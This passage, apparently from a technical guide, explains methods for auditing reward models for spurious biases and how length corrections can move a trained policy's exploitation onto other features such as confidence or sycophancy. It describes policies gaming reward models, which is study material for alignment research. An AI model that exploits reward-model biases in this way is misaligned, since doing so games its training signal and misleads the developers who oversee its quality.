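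A regression cannot include an entire text, so the analyst has to summarise the text in numbers. The summary might count words in categories such as emotion or health, or it might be an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model produces to represent the text. Lin and colleagues adapt the formula from Chernozhukov and colleagues to bound the bias from what the summary leaves out. The bound depends on how well the summary predicts the outcome, which they call *fidelity*, and on the overlap between texts with and without the attribute.

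A more detailed summary of the text predicts the outcome better, but it may also predict almost perfectly which texts have the attribute, leaving few comparable texts without it. This problem is acute for reward models. An auditor could eliminate the residual by using the reward model's internal representation of the text as the summary, but if that representation also identifies the attribute, no comparable texts would remain.

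Lin and colleagues first tested the method on Amazon reviews, with an artificial outcome that depended on ten word categories. As they increased the number of categories in the summary from two to nine, their estimates moved closer to the true effects. They then used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial had measured the true difference. Most summaries gave an effect in the right direction, but every confidence interval included zero as well as the true effect. One embedding, MPNet, had very poor overlap. When they compressed MPNet and another embedding to 200 numbers each, both estimates moved from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it. Auditors who use embeddings as controls should try compressing them.

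Lin and colleagues also calculated how much explanatory power one of the summaries with the best results lost when they left out relevant categories such as exercise, or masked drug names and weights in the posts. Hidden features of that strength would not have reversed the estimate. However, this comparison uses the strength of the dropped information directly, so it may understate the threat for the reasons Cinelli and Hazlett give. It also does not account for sampling error, which was large enough to leave the direction of the effect uncertain. Lin and colleagues report a "robustness value" too, but theirs is the estimate divided by a measure of scale, not a share of variance, so auditors cannot compare it with a figure like 9.5%.

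In a later paper, *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, the same researchers (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) applied the bound to how badly a model could perform on a new kind of text that differs from the old in ways its representation misses. They used GPT-4.1's results on MATH, a set of competition problems, to predict its performance on altered versions of the problems. A standard adjustment for the visible differences overestimated its performance, especially when the alterations changed the reasoning a problem required and not only its numbers. The worst-case bound reached the true performance once they assumed strong enough hidden differences, but any bound will do so if it is wide enough. An auditor would therefore need to choose the assumed strength in advance, for example by comparison with measured features.

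Lin and colleagues also trained models to do well in the worst case. On both an emotional tone dataset and a hate speech dataset, allowing for some hidden difference improved performance on the new texts, but allowing for too much reduced it. The best setting was about 0.8 for emotional tone and 0.06 for hate speech, so a value that suits one dataset may be far too cautious for another.

An auditor faces a similar problem when using a reward model's accuracy on audit data to predict its accuracy on an optimised policy's responses. The bound could allow for hidden differences between the two sets of responses, but like the bounds on a policy's value, it assumes overlap between them, which optimisation tends to reduce.

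## Searching for the hidden features

A robustness value is how strong a hidden feature would have to be to cancel a result, but it doesn't show whether such a feature exists. To find out, an auditor can search the votes for features that predict which response wins, or search the reward model for features that raise its scores. The two searches can give different results, because a reward model can inherit biases from the language model it was built from, and the votes alone would not reveal those. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models and found that they favour different human values depending on the language model each was built from.

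### Learning features from response pairs

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search preference data without starting from a list of suspected features. They convert the two responses in each pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other to get a list of numbers describing how the responses differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to approximate each difference using only a few features. With their settings, it learns 32 features for each dataset, and a typical pair involves four of them.

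The features have no names at first, so a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues drop the feature if the results don't correlate with its measured strength. A logistic regression then estimates how much each remaining feature changes the win rate, controlling for length.

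The results differ widely between datasets. The table gives some of the changes in win rate, in percentage points. HH-RLHF and PRISM appeared in earlier sections, and Community Alignment is a newer dataset of conversations about values.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
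| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Arena's voters penalize refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators prefer them when the request is harmful. Developers often train on a mixture of datasets, so an auditor should search each one separately, because opposite preferences could cancel out in the mixture even though the reward model has learned both.

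Arena's regression controls for some style features, but not for refusal. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Arena's votes got 8.9% of the safety questions on the benchmark RewardBench 2 right, where guessing would get 25%. After they reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a retrained model got 46.2% right. Reversing those votes also moved 16 of 30 language models by at least 50 points in a ranking calculated like Arena's.

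A feature can predict votes without being what voters care about. Voters in Community Alignment seem to dislike sustainability, even though three-quarters of them describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found responses that brought up the environment when the user had asked about something else, such as what to wear to a formal event. The voters were probably objecting to irrelevance, but a reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when the user asks about it.

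The method can find only features that differ between the responses in a pair. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instructions, but PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values. As a result, PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, and Community Alignment's differ mostly in content. A search of Community Alignment would reveal little about tone, even if its voters cared about it a lot.

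Embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly for this reason. An auditor who left them in might find features that merely accompany correct answers.

The search also explains more in some datasets than in others. On average, the features improved on guessing by 67% as much as a reward model trained on the same votes did. The figure was 93% for Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so an auditor of HH-RLHF would still have to explain most of the predictable preference.

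### Writing principles that reproduce the votes

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, the source of the earlier figures for voters' preference for length, Findeis and colleagues start from the votes and look for principles that would reproduce them. This reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and use them to train a model.

A language model sees one pair at a time, along with the vote, and proposes rules that could explain the vote, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining rule to every pair and records which response the rule favours, or that the rule isn't relevant. The final list, called a constitution, contains the rules that apply to at least 10% of pairs and match more votes than they contradict.

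The language model might propose only preferences it shares. Findeis and colleagues tested this by reversing all the votes in a set of AlpacaEval comparisons. The annotating model agreed with 27% of the reversed votes without a constitution and 66% with one. The search can therefore find preferences opposed to the model's own, at least when they are as obvious as these.

It can also detect differences between datasets. A rule favouring neutrality over information matched 58.0% of PRISM votes where it applied but only 40.8% of Arena votes, which fits the preference for neutral language that Movva and colleagues found in PRISM.

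The 10% threshold is a weakness for an audit, because rare features can have large effects. In Movva and colleagues' analysis, only 9% of HH-RLHF pairs had responses that differed in whether they went along with a violent or illegal request. An auditor can lower the threshold, but more rules will then fit by chance.

A more basic problem is that the same written principle can give different results depending on how it is applied. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), which Findeis co-wrote, kept the principles fixed and varied how they were applied. A language model reading the whole constitution chose the same response as a simple majority vote of the principles only 73% of the time. Different language models applying the same principle also agreed 73% of the time on which response it favoured, compared with 81% for repeated use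 of one model. Rewriting vague principles raised the first figure to 78%.

To control for a discovered principle, an auditor therefore has to apply it with the same model and prompt throughout, and check that the resulting labels are accurate. Inaccurate labels leave part of the bias in place, as in the earlier example about tone.

Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from each method on five datasets. Forty-three of their 50 features significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles missed Arena voters' dislike of refusals and preference for formatting. But when both sets were included in the same regression, 34 of the features and 21 of the principles were significant, so both methods are worth running.

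### Searching the reward model itself

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) audited Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested and then the top model on RewardBench 2. The audit looked for attributes that the reward model rewards but Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger language model, disfavors.

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as workplace emails and conspiracy theories, and generated prompts for each. Six language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, in order of score, and proposed attributes that the high-scoring ones shared. The scores it was shown were reversed, so that the task appeared to be finding the faults of bad answers.

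Wang and colleagues tested each proposed attribute by having a language model add it to existing responses while trying to change nothing else. Over five rounds, they kept the attributes that raised the reward most and that the judge preferred least, asked for variations on them, and tested again. This worked better than testing the same number of attributes in a single round, though they ran each version of the search only once.

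The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues tested these on new prompts with three rewriting models and required a significant effect with at least two of the models. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows four of the ten and, in the last row, one that failed.

| Attribute added | Topic | Change in reward, by rewriter | Judge prefers the version with it |
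|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% |
| An unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% |
| A suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 23%, 57%, 21% |
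| Long bullet points instead of short ones | TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a bonus of 1.2 means a response with triple spaces would beat the same response with normal spacing 77% of the time. In one example of the second attribute, the original response said only that it couldn't provide information about a newspaper's publication history. The rewrite added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief.

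Triple spaces and invented quotations are clearly flaws, but some of the other findings depend on trusting the judge. A suggestion to see a professional may be patronising or kind to someone who has asked about contrails. When the judge rates an attribute as undesirable, an auditor should have people look at examples before calling it spurious.

The effect of triple spaces also depends heavily on the topic. Wang and colleagues tested it on all 20 topics and found a bonus of 2.37 for conspiracy theories and a penalty of 3.68 for workplace emails. The effect was positive in 13 topics and negative in seven, and averaged only 0.07 across topics. An auditor who entered spacing as a single term in a regression on all the prompts would conclude that it hardly mattered, but a policy that can recognise the topic could still exploit it.

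*RewardExplainer* (2026) used only 50 response pairs, scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, to identify six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable rubric. A rubric makes suspected biases easy to spot, but like a constitution, it needs a model to apply it.

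### Biases that earlier audits have found

An auditor can start with the biases that researchers have already found. Measuring these takes less work than an open-ended search, and that search is more useful once the regression includes them. Fein and colleagues looked for five kinds of bias in current reward models and sorted them by whether they can be reduced just by removing a single direction from the model's activations, the correction described earlier for length.

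| Bias | What changes the score | Does removing one direction work? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Wordiness, which some models reward and others penalise | Yes |
| Overconfidence | A flat statement instead of a hedged one | Yes |
| Position | The order in which answers appear | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user | No |
| Model style | Resemblance to the writing of a particular language model | No |

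The last two are harder for auditors as well as developers. A regression can include a word count, but no simple count captures agreement with the user, because agreement depends on what the user said. Resemblance to a particular model's writing may not correspond to any phrase that a person or a language model would propose in a search.

Formatting is another candidate confounder. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examines biases towards formatting such as lists and emoji. Arena's regression already includes terms for several formatting features, but many reward-model audits control only for length.

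### Confirming a suspect by rewriting

A feature found in existing responses may only be correlated with whatever raises the score. Rewriting a response to change only that feature tests its effect more directly, but the rewriter, usually a language model, may change other things too.

The last row of the audit table shows that relying on one rewriter can be misleading. When GPT-5 mini lengthened the bullet points, the reward rose by 6.37 points, the largest effect in the audit. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did the same, it rose by 0.27 and 0.99. GPT-5 mini must have changed something that the other two didn't, or changed it much more. Length is an obvious candidate, since it is hard to write longer bullet points without adding words.

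Wang and colleagues also checked whether the rewrites contained the intended attribute, and for 16 of the 17 attributes, over 90% did. GPT-5 mini graded how minimal the changes were and gave nearly all the rewrites 9 or 10 out of 10. But it had written a third of them itself, and the disagreement over bullet points arose despite the high grades. Comparing several rewriters is the stronger check, although it won't catch a side effect that they all share.

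One shared side effect is polish. Some of the original responses came from a model with only a billion parameters, and a much stronger rewriter may tidy them up even when told not to. *RATE*, by Reber and colleagues, deals with this by rewriting twice. Suppose a confident response contains a few typos, and that confidence is worth 0.5 points and fixing the typos is worth 0.4. The auditor asks a model to hedge the response, then asks it to make the hedged version confident again, and the model also fixes the typos.

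| Version | Tone | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Confident | Yes | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | Hedged | No | 1.9 |
| Second rewrite | Confident | No | 2.4 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the effect of confidence look like only 0.1, because the rewrite also removed the typos, which hides most of the effect. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct 0.5, since neither has typos. The original and the second rewrite are supposed to be the same, so the 0.4 gap between them measures the side effect of rewriting.

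Few of the original responses had the attributes Wang and colleagues were testing, so they saved money by comparing the originals directly with the rewrites instead of rewriting twice. Their judge rated most of the rewrites poorly, so polish alone is unlikely to explain the higher rewards, but it may account for part of the size of the effects.

Rewriting twice cancels only changes that are the same in both rewrites. If adding a hedge always lengthens the response and removing it always shortens the response, the comparison still mixes tone with length. The auditor can ask the rewriter to keep the length fixed, as Wang and colleagues did, and then count the words to check. The effects also apply only to responses like those tested, as the triple spaces show.

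### Negative controls

Epidemiologists check for hidden bias with a negative control, a comparison that shouldn't show an effect. For example, a flu vaccine can't prevent deaths before the flu season begins, so if vaccinated people die less often than unvaccinated people during that time, they were probably healthier to begin with.

An auditor can adapt the idea to reward models by pairing responses with the wrong prompts. For example, the auditor could take an answer about stale bread, with and without headings, and score both versions as answers to a question about tax law. Neither version helps the person who asked, so the headings should not raise the score. Developers have also used mismatched prompts in training, but here they serve only as a test.

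Suppose headings raise scores by 0.6 on average when responses are paired with their own prompts, and by 0.5 when they are paired with wrong ones. Most of the bonus then doesn't come from headings making a useful answer easier to read. If headings have no effect on the mismatched responses, the result is harder to interpret. The reward model may reward headings only when they help, or it may give every irrelevant response the same very low score. The auditor can tell these apart by checking whether the scores of mismatched responses vary with anything else, such as grammar. Using many wrong prompts is also important, because a bonus can change sign between topics.

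The nearest equivalent for votes is to test how well the responses predict the winner without the prompt. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt hardly improved predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, accuracy rose from 0.717 to at most 0.726 on average. This is only weak evidence that voters care little about whether a response fits the question, because a response often reveals its prompt, for instance by beginning with advice for a cheap trip to Rome. On HH-RLHF the prompt made more difference, raising the figure from 0.647 to 0.674.

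The search also needs a negative control. An auditor can shuffle the votes at random and rerun the whole search. Any features it then reports are false alarms, and their number gives a rough idea of how many of the original findings are false.

### Adding the feature and recalculating the bound

After confirming a hidden feature, the auditor measures it in every response, adds it to the regression and recalculates the estimate and the robustness value. Movva and colleagues control for length when they estimate the effects of their features, but they don't calculate a sensitivity bound, so combining the feature search with a sensitivity bound is an adaptation of their method.

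The earlier regression example had a t-statistic of 10 with 10,000 degrees of freedom, and a robustness value of 9.5%. Suppose a search then finds that flattery explains 12% of the leftover variance in the score. Its effect on the estimate depends on how flattery relates to the attribute under study.

| Flattery's relation to the attribute | New t-statistic | New robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| Accompanies it and raises the score | 3.1 | 3.0% |
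| Unrelated to it | 10.7 | 10.1% |
| Accompanies it and lowers the score | 17.8 | 16.3% |

In the first and third rows, flattery explains 4% of the attribute's leftover variance. In the first row, flattery accounted for about 70% of the original estimate, and a much weaker hidden feature could now explain the rest. In the second row, the estimate stays the same but becomes slightly more secure, because the regression leaves less variance unexplained. In the third row, flattery had been hiding part of the attribute's effect.

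The auditor should search for features in one part of the data and recalculate how well they predict the outcome in another. A search tries many features and keeps the best predictors, so some will look stronger in the data searched than they really are. The auditor also has to ask whether a new feature is a confounder or part of the quality the audit is trying to measure, as worked steps might be.

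### Why an empty search is weak evidence

A search can find nothing because there is no hidden feature or because the method missed it. Wang and colleagues tested their method by planting biases in a reward model's scores. They added a bonus for openings such as "Sure", for section headings or for lists, and checked whether the language model proposed the right attribute. It often did, even when random noise nearly hid the bonus. It did best when only some of the responses had the attribute.

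The success with faint signals is less reassuring than it sounds. Wang and colleagues take it to mean that the model was not relying only on differences between high-scoring and low-scoring responses, but headings and lists are well-known biases that a language model may propose whatever the data look like. Triple spaces would be a harder test. The researchers also ran only ten trials for each condition, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 72%.

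The judge can also cause an audit to miss biases. Wang and colleagues discard attributes the judge prefers, because they are looking for disagreement between the judge and the reward model. If both favour a confident tone, it will not appear in the results. Ending with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, but the judge showed no preference either way, so it isn't one of the ten. An auditor can reduce this problem by using human judges, or by keeping every attribute that raises the reward and deciding later which ones improve quality.

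A search that would find one large feature can also miss many small ones. The ten weak features in the earlier regression example could together cancel the estimate, yet each might fall below the significance threshold or apply to too few pairs. No method described here can find a feature that is absent from the responses it examines. Lamparth and colleagues define a spurious feature relative to a particular set of responses, so the list of spurious features can change when an optimised policy starts to write differently.

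When a search finds nothing, the result is more informative if the auditor also planted several unfamiliar features of different strengths and reports which ones the method found. Reward scores allow a further check because they have no noise, so any variance that the measured features don't explain must have a cause in the text. If 40% of the variance is unexplained, a search that finds nothing has missed that cause.

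## Why a correction can move exploitation to another feature

A developer fits a correction on a fixed set of audit responses, but an optimised policy writes its own responses. Removing a length bonus changes how often the policy writes each kind of response, so features correlated with length change too. Lamparth and colleagues analyse this mechanism, which can operate even when the correction works perfectly on the audit data.

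Suppose half of a policy's drafts are long. Long drafts tend to contain caveats, so only 20% of them sound confident, compared with 80% of short ones. The reward model gives one point for length and one for a confident tone, and neither makes an answer better. The correction removes the point for length. With β = 1, the formula for the best policy gives these shares:

| | Starting policy | Optimised against the original reward | Optimised against the corrected reward |
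|---|---|---|---|
| Long responses | 50% | 61% | 36% |
| Confident responses | 50% | 61% | 73% |

After the correction, the policy produces fewer long responses, as the developer intended. But the length bonus had also favoured responses full of caveats, so removing it makes the policy's responses sound confident more often. An auditor who measured only length would miss this change and record the correction as a success.

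### Linear reliance and the correction that subtracts it

Lamparth and colleagues define the *linear reliance* of a reward model on a list of features as the coefficients of the linear formula that best fits its scores on the audit data:

score ≈ g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + g₃ × quality + …

The best fit is the one with the smallest average squared error. The standard correction for length then subtracts the length term:

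corrected score = score − g₁ × length

If an auditor refits the formula to the corrected scores, the coefficient for length is exactly zero and the others are unchanged. A check for linear reliance on length will therefore pass on the audit data used to fit the correction, whatever the policy does later.

Several published corrections work similarly. A fixed length penalty has the same form, except that the developer chooses the coefficient instead of estimating it. Fein and colleagues remove a linear probe from a reward model's activations, which fits a looser definition of a correction as any change that brings reliance on the target feature closer to zero on the audit data.

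Linear reliance depends on both the reward model and the responses. In the earlier example of a length bonus that levels off, 300-word and 500-word responses scored the same, but the straight-line correction subtracted more from the 500-word ones. For a policy that writes only those two lengths, the correction adds a new penalty on length.

Differences between prompts can also distort the estimate. If hard questions get longer answers and lower scores, a regression across all prompts will estimate a negative reliance on length even if length doesn't affect scores among answers to the same question. The policy cannot choose its prompts, so only differences among answers to the same prompt affect what it learns. Lamparth and colleagues therefore offer a version that first subtracts each prompt's averages from its scores and features. Its correction also stays the same when a reward model adds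 a constant to every score for a prompt, which matters because preference votes don't determine that constant.

### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy optimised against the original reward with the one optimised against the corrected reward. They use the two measures introduced earlier, the change in true reward and off-target drift, and count drift only in spurious features.

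| Outcome | True reward | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | None changes |
| Contaminated success | Rises | At least one changes |
| Neutral bias substitution | Stays the same | At least one changes |
| Harmful bias substitution | Falls | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | None changes |
| No effect | Stays the same | None changes |
| Dependence on the audit data | The outcome differs when the developer fits the correction on other audit data | |

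The last row describes how the other labels can change, so it can apply together with any of them.

A feature is spurious here if the average true reward does not depend on it among audit responses to the same prompt that match on every other listed feature. Length is often not spurious by this definition, because longer answers can be more complete. Any feature with real value of its own counts as relevant, and the table excludes shifts towards relevant features. Lamparth and colleagues accept that this undercounts substitution, since a policy can also overuse a partly useful feature.

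The table also uses only averages. If a correction makes a policy more confident about history and less confident about chemistry, the two changes could cancel, and the table would show no drift.

### A worked case

Lamparth and colleagues work through a case simple enough to solve exactly. Responses have three features: length, confidence and quality. In the starting policy's drafts, each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and σ with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The reward model and the true reward are

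score = a × length + b × confidence + w × quality

true reward = w × quality

For a single feature y with weight c, multiplying a bell curve proportional to exp(−y²/2) by the best policy's factor of exp(score/β) gives one proportional to exp(−(y − c/β)²/2), which has the same width but is shifted by c/β. With several features, each feature's average also shifts because of its correlations with the others. For example, average confidence shifts by b/β because of the reward for confidence, and by a further ρa/β because of the reward for length.

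The correction removes the a × length term. The table gives each feature's average before and after the correction, with a = b = w = 1, β = 4, ρ = −0.5 and σ = 0.3.

| Feature | Original reward | Corrected reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | (a + ρb + σw)/β = 0.20 | (ρb + σw)/β = −0.05 | −a/β = −0.25 |
| Confidence | (ρa + b)/β = 0.125 | b/β = 0.25 | −ρa/β = +0.125 |
| Quality | (σa + w)/β = 0.325 | w/β = 0.25 | −σa/β = −0.075 |

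The change in true reward is w times the change in quality, or −σaw/β, which is also −0.075 here. Confidence rises and true reward falls, so the outcome is harmful bias substitution. The changes are small because β = 4 keeps the policy close to its starting point. With β = 0.4, they would all be ten times larger.

Removing the bonus for length lowers quality, even though length itself contributes nothing to quality. Longer responses tend to be better in the starting policy's drafts, so the bonus had been raising quality by accident. Removing only part of the bonus would still lower quality, in proportion to the amount removed.

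Average length ends slightly below its starting level, although the corrected reward has no term for length. Rewarding confidence shortens responses slightly more than rewarding quality lengthens them. Optimisation can therefore change a feature even when the reward does not rely on it.

The change in confidence does not depend on b, the reward for confidence. Even if b were zero, average confidence would rise by 0.125, from −0.125 back to the policy's starting value of 0. Confidence rises because the length bonus no longer lowers it. Lamparth and colleagues describe substitution as redirecting optimisation pressure, but here the reward favours confidence equally strongly before and after the correction.

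Pressure can move to other features if the training procedure rescales the rewards. Subtracting the length term usually narrows the spread of the scores. Reinforcement learning set-ups often divide scores by their spread, which gives the remaining terms more influence. Lamparth and colleagues define a version of the correction that restores the original spread. If length is unrelated to both confidence and quality (ρ and σ are zero), restoring the spread multiplies the remaining weights by about 1.22, and average confidence rises from 0.25 to 0.31. It would not rise if b were zero. Quality rises by the same amount, so this is a contaminated success.

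### Which way length and other features are correlated

In the worked case, the sign of the correlation ρ determines whether confidence rises or falls, and there are reasons to expect ρ to be negative in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite research showing that language models can hedge and elaborate more when they are unsure, which makes long responses less confident. Reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower. A length penalty would then remove hedging, and the reward model would score the resulting responses higher.

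The evidence on sycophancy is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjustment for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not (95% CI 108.9 to 140.0). This suggests that a length penalty could make a policy more sycophantic. But when the models answered separately whether the poster was at fault, their verdicts had no reliable association with the length of their full responses. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training a policy to exploit a reward model's bias towards verbosity made it more sycophantic, which suggests the opposite correlation.

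These figures pool responses from several models, but ρ in the formula describes the drafts of one starting policy. An auditor can estimate ρ by sampling several drafts from that policy for each prompt and measuring both features.

### Why audit scores cannot identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from audit data alone can always distinguish success from contaminated success, bias substitution or overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in that data.

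The proof constructs four situations with identical audit data and different outcomes. In the audit data, length, confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The reward model adds the three together, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length. All of this is the same in each situation. Only the starting policy differs, in how strongly length is correlated with the other two features in its drafts. With β = 4, the formulas from the worked case give these results:

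| ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 | +0.125 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.125 | −0.075 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 | Overcorrection |

Any score that depends only on the audit data is the same in all four rows, so the auditor cannot use it to tell the rows apart. Knowing the true reward of the audit responses does not help, because the auditor still does not know how often each starting policy produces each kind of response.

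The result applies to most of the measures that developers report for reward models, including ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs and linear reliance itself. It still applies if a benchmark adds features or test pairs. Chatbot Arena and length-controlled AlpacaEval are exceptions because they evaluate responses that the policies write. But neither reports how other spurious features changed, so they cannot distinguish success from contaminated success.

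The theorem shows that audit scores can fail, but not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and its policy's performance was 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. So an accuracy score is useful for choosing between reward models, but it cannot guarantee that a particular correction worked.

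The proof also requires the audit data to differ from the starting policy's drafts. If the audit data are a sample of those drafts and the auditor knows β, the auditor can weight each draft by exp(score/β) to imitate the optimised policy, and then estimate every change in the outcome table. Lamparth and colleagues treat this weighting as a way to evaluate the policy, and warn that it is unreliable when the optimised policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

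In the worked case, the weighting breaks down quickly as β decreases. With β = 4 and the original reward, 1,000 weighted drafts are about as informative as 850 drafts from the optimised policy. With β = 0.4, nearly all the weight falls on a few extreme drafts, and even a million weighted drafts would be less informative than one draft from the optimised policy.

Measures based on rankings also don't measure the scale of the scores, even when the starting policy is fixed. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but the trained policy then behaves as if the developer had halved the KL coefficient β. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores, so two reward models with the same ranking accuracy can produce policies that differ in both quality and style.

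### What measuring the optimised policies adds

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor can identify the outcome with three further inputs: responses from both optimised policies, the true reward of those responses, and a list of the spurious features. This is possible because each change in the outcome table is a difference between the two policies' averages, and every combination of changes matches exactly one outcome.

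This theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and its inputs are hard to obtain. Auditors rarely know the true reward, so they rely on substitutes such as accuracy on questions with known answers. These substitutes can miss a loss of quality, as when multiple-choice questions don't detect a decline in the accuracy of open-ended answers.

The result depends just as much on which features the auditor lists. In the worked case, an auditor who listed only length as spurious would find that true reward fell and that no other listed feature changed. The auditor would then classify the outcome as overcorrection instead of harmful bias substitution, and might weaken the correction instead of looking at confidence. A clean result rules out changes only in the average levels of the listed features, because the policy may have moved to a feature that nobody measured.

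### When the choice of audit data decides the outcome

In the worked case, the choice of audit data doesn't affect the correction because the scores follow a linear formula exactly. A regression on any sufficiently varied set of responses recovers the same coefficient for length. Real reward models are not linear, so the coefficient can depend on which responses an auditor uses.

Lamparth and colleagues show this by adding a length² term to the score. They keep the reward model and the starting policy fixed, with ρ = 0.3 and σ = 0.2, and change only the average length of the audit responses.

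| Average length of the audit responses | Reliance on length | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the starting policy's | 1.00 | −0.15 | −0.10 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 1.5 standard deviations shorter | −1.40 | +0.21 | +0.14 | Contaminated success |

Among the short audit responses, longer ones tend to score lower because these responses lie on the downward-sloping side of the curve. The estimated reliance on length is therefore negative, and subtracting it adds a bonus for length. By the same formulas, the optimised policy's average length then rises by 0.70 standard deviations. The correction was meant to reduce length bias but made the responses longer. It still counts as a contaminated success because longer responses are better in this example. The outcome table does not show whether the policy's use of the target feature fell,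 so an auditor has to check this separately.

### Whether a falling feature counts as substitution

Any change in another spurious feature counts as bias substitution, even a decrease. Suppose ρ is +0.5 in the original worked case instead of −0.5. The length bonus now raises confidence, so removing it lowers average confidence from 0.375 to 0.25. The policy then uses less of both spurious features, but true reward still falls by 0.075. The outcome is therefore harmful bias substitution, as it was when confidence rose.

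In Lamparth and colleagues' proof, confidence falls in the row labelled "harmful substitution". They also simulated each outcome with reward models fitted to 100,000 artificial votes. The neutral and harmful substitution examples both used ρ = +0.5, and the second spurious feature fell by 0.156 in both.

This problem affects the label, not the theorem about audit data. If ρ changes from 0.5 to −0.5 in the two middle rows of the proof, confidence rises by 0.125 and nothing else changes. The audit data are still identical, so audit scores cannot reliably detect substitution in the ordinary sense of the word either.

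"Substitution" formally means only that another spurious feature changed and true reward did not improve. Most readers will take it to mean that the policy stopped exploiting one feature and started exploiting another, so an auditor who uses the term should state the direction of the change and whether the reward model favours it. In Lamparth and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment, for example, a length penalty made the policy express more confidence, which fits the ordinary meaning better.

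A feature can increase after a correction without being newly exploited. When b was zero in the worked case, confidence rose only to its starting level and had no effect on the reward model's score. Comparing the corrected policy with both the starting policy and the uncorrected one would reveal this.

The strict definition also makes a clean result unlikely, because success and overcorrection in the worked case require ρ to be exactly zero, which is almost never true of real features. Lamparth and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring changes within the margin of sampling error. They apply the margin to each feature separately and count one change outside it as enough, which they acknowledge will produce false alarms. With ten independent features and a 95% margin for each, an auditor would find at least one apparent change 40% of the time even if nothing had changed. With a very large sample,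 an auditor can also flag real changes that are too small to matter.

### The precedent in image classifiers

Li, Evtimov and colleagues had already found a similar problem in image recognition. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) studies shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training images but fail elsewhere. Earlier methods had mostly assumed that the training data contain only one shortcut. To test what happens with two, the researchers built UrbanCars, a dataset of car images labelled by body type, background and another object in the scene. A classifier meant to recognise body type can use either the background or the object as a shortcut.

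Correcting for one shortcut made the classifiers rely more on the other. Lamparth and colleagues summarise that the correction reduced the loss of accuracy on images that lacked both shortcuts, but increased the loss associated with the uncorrected one. An overall improvement could therefore hide a growing dependence on the other shortcut. The researchers also proposed a training method, Last Layer Ensemble, that reduces reliance on several shortcuts without this side effect.

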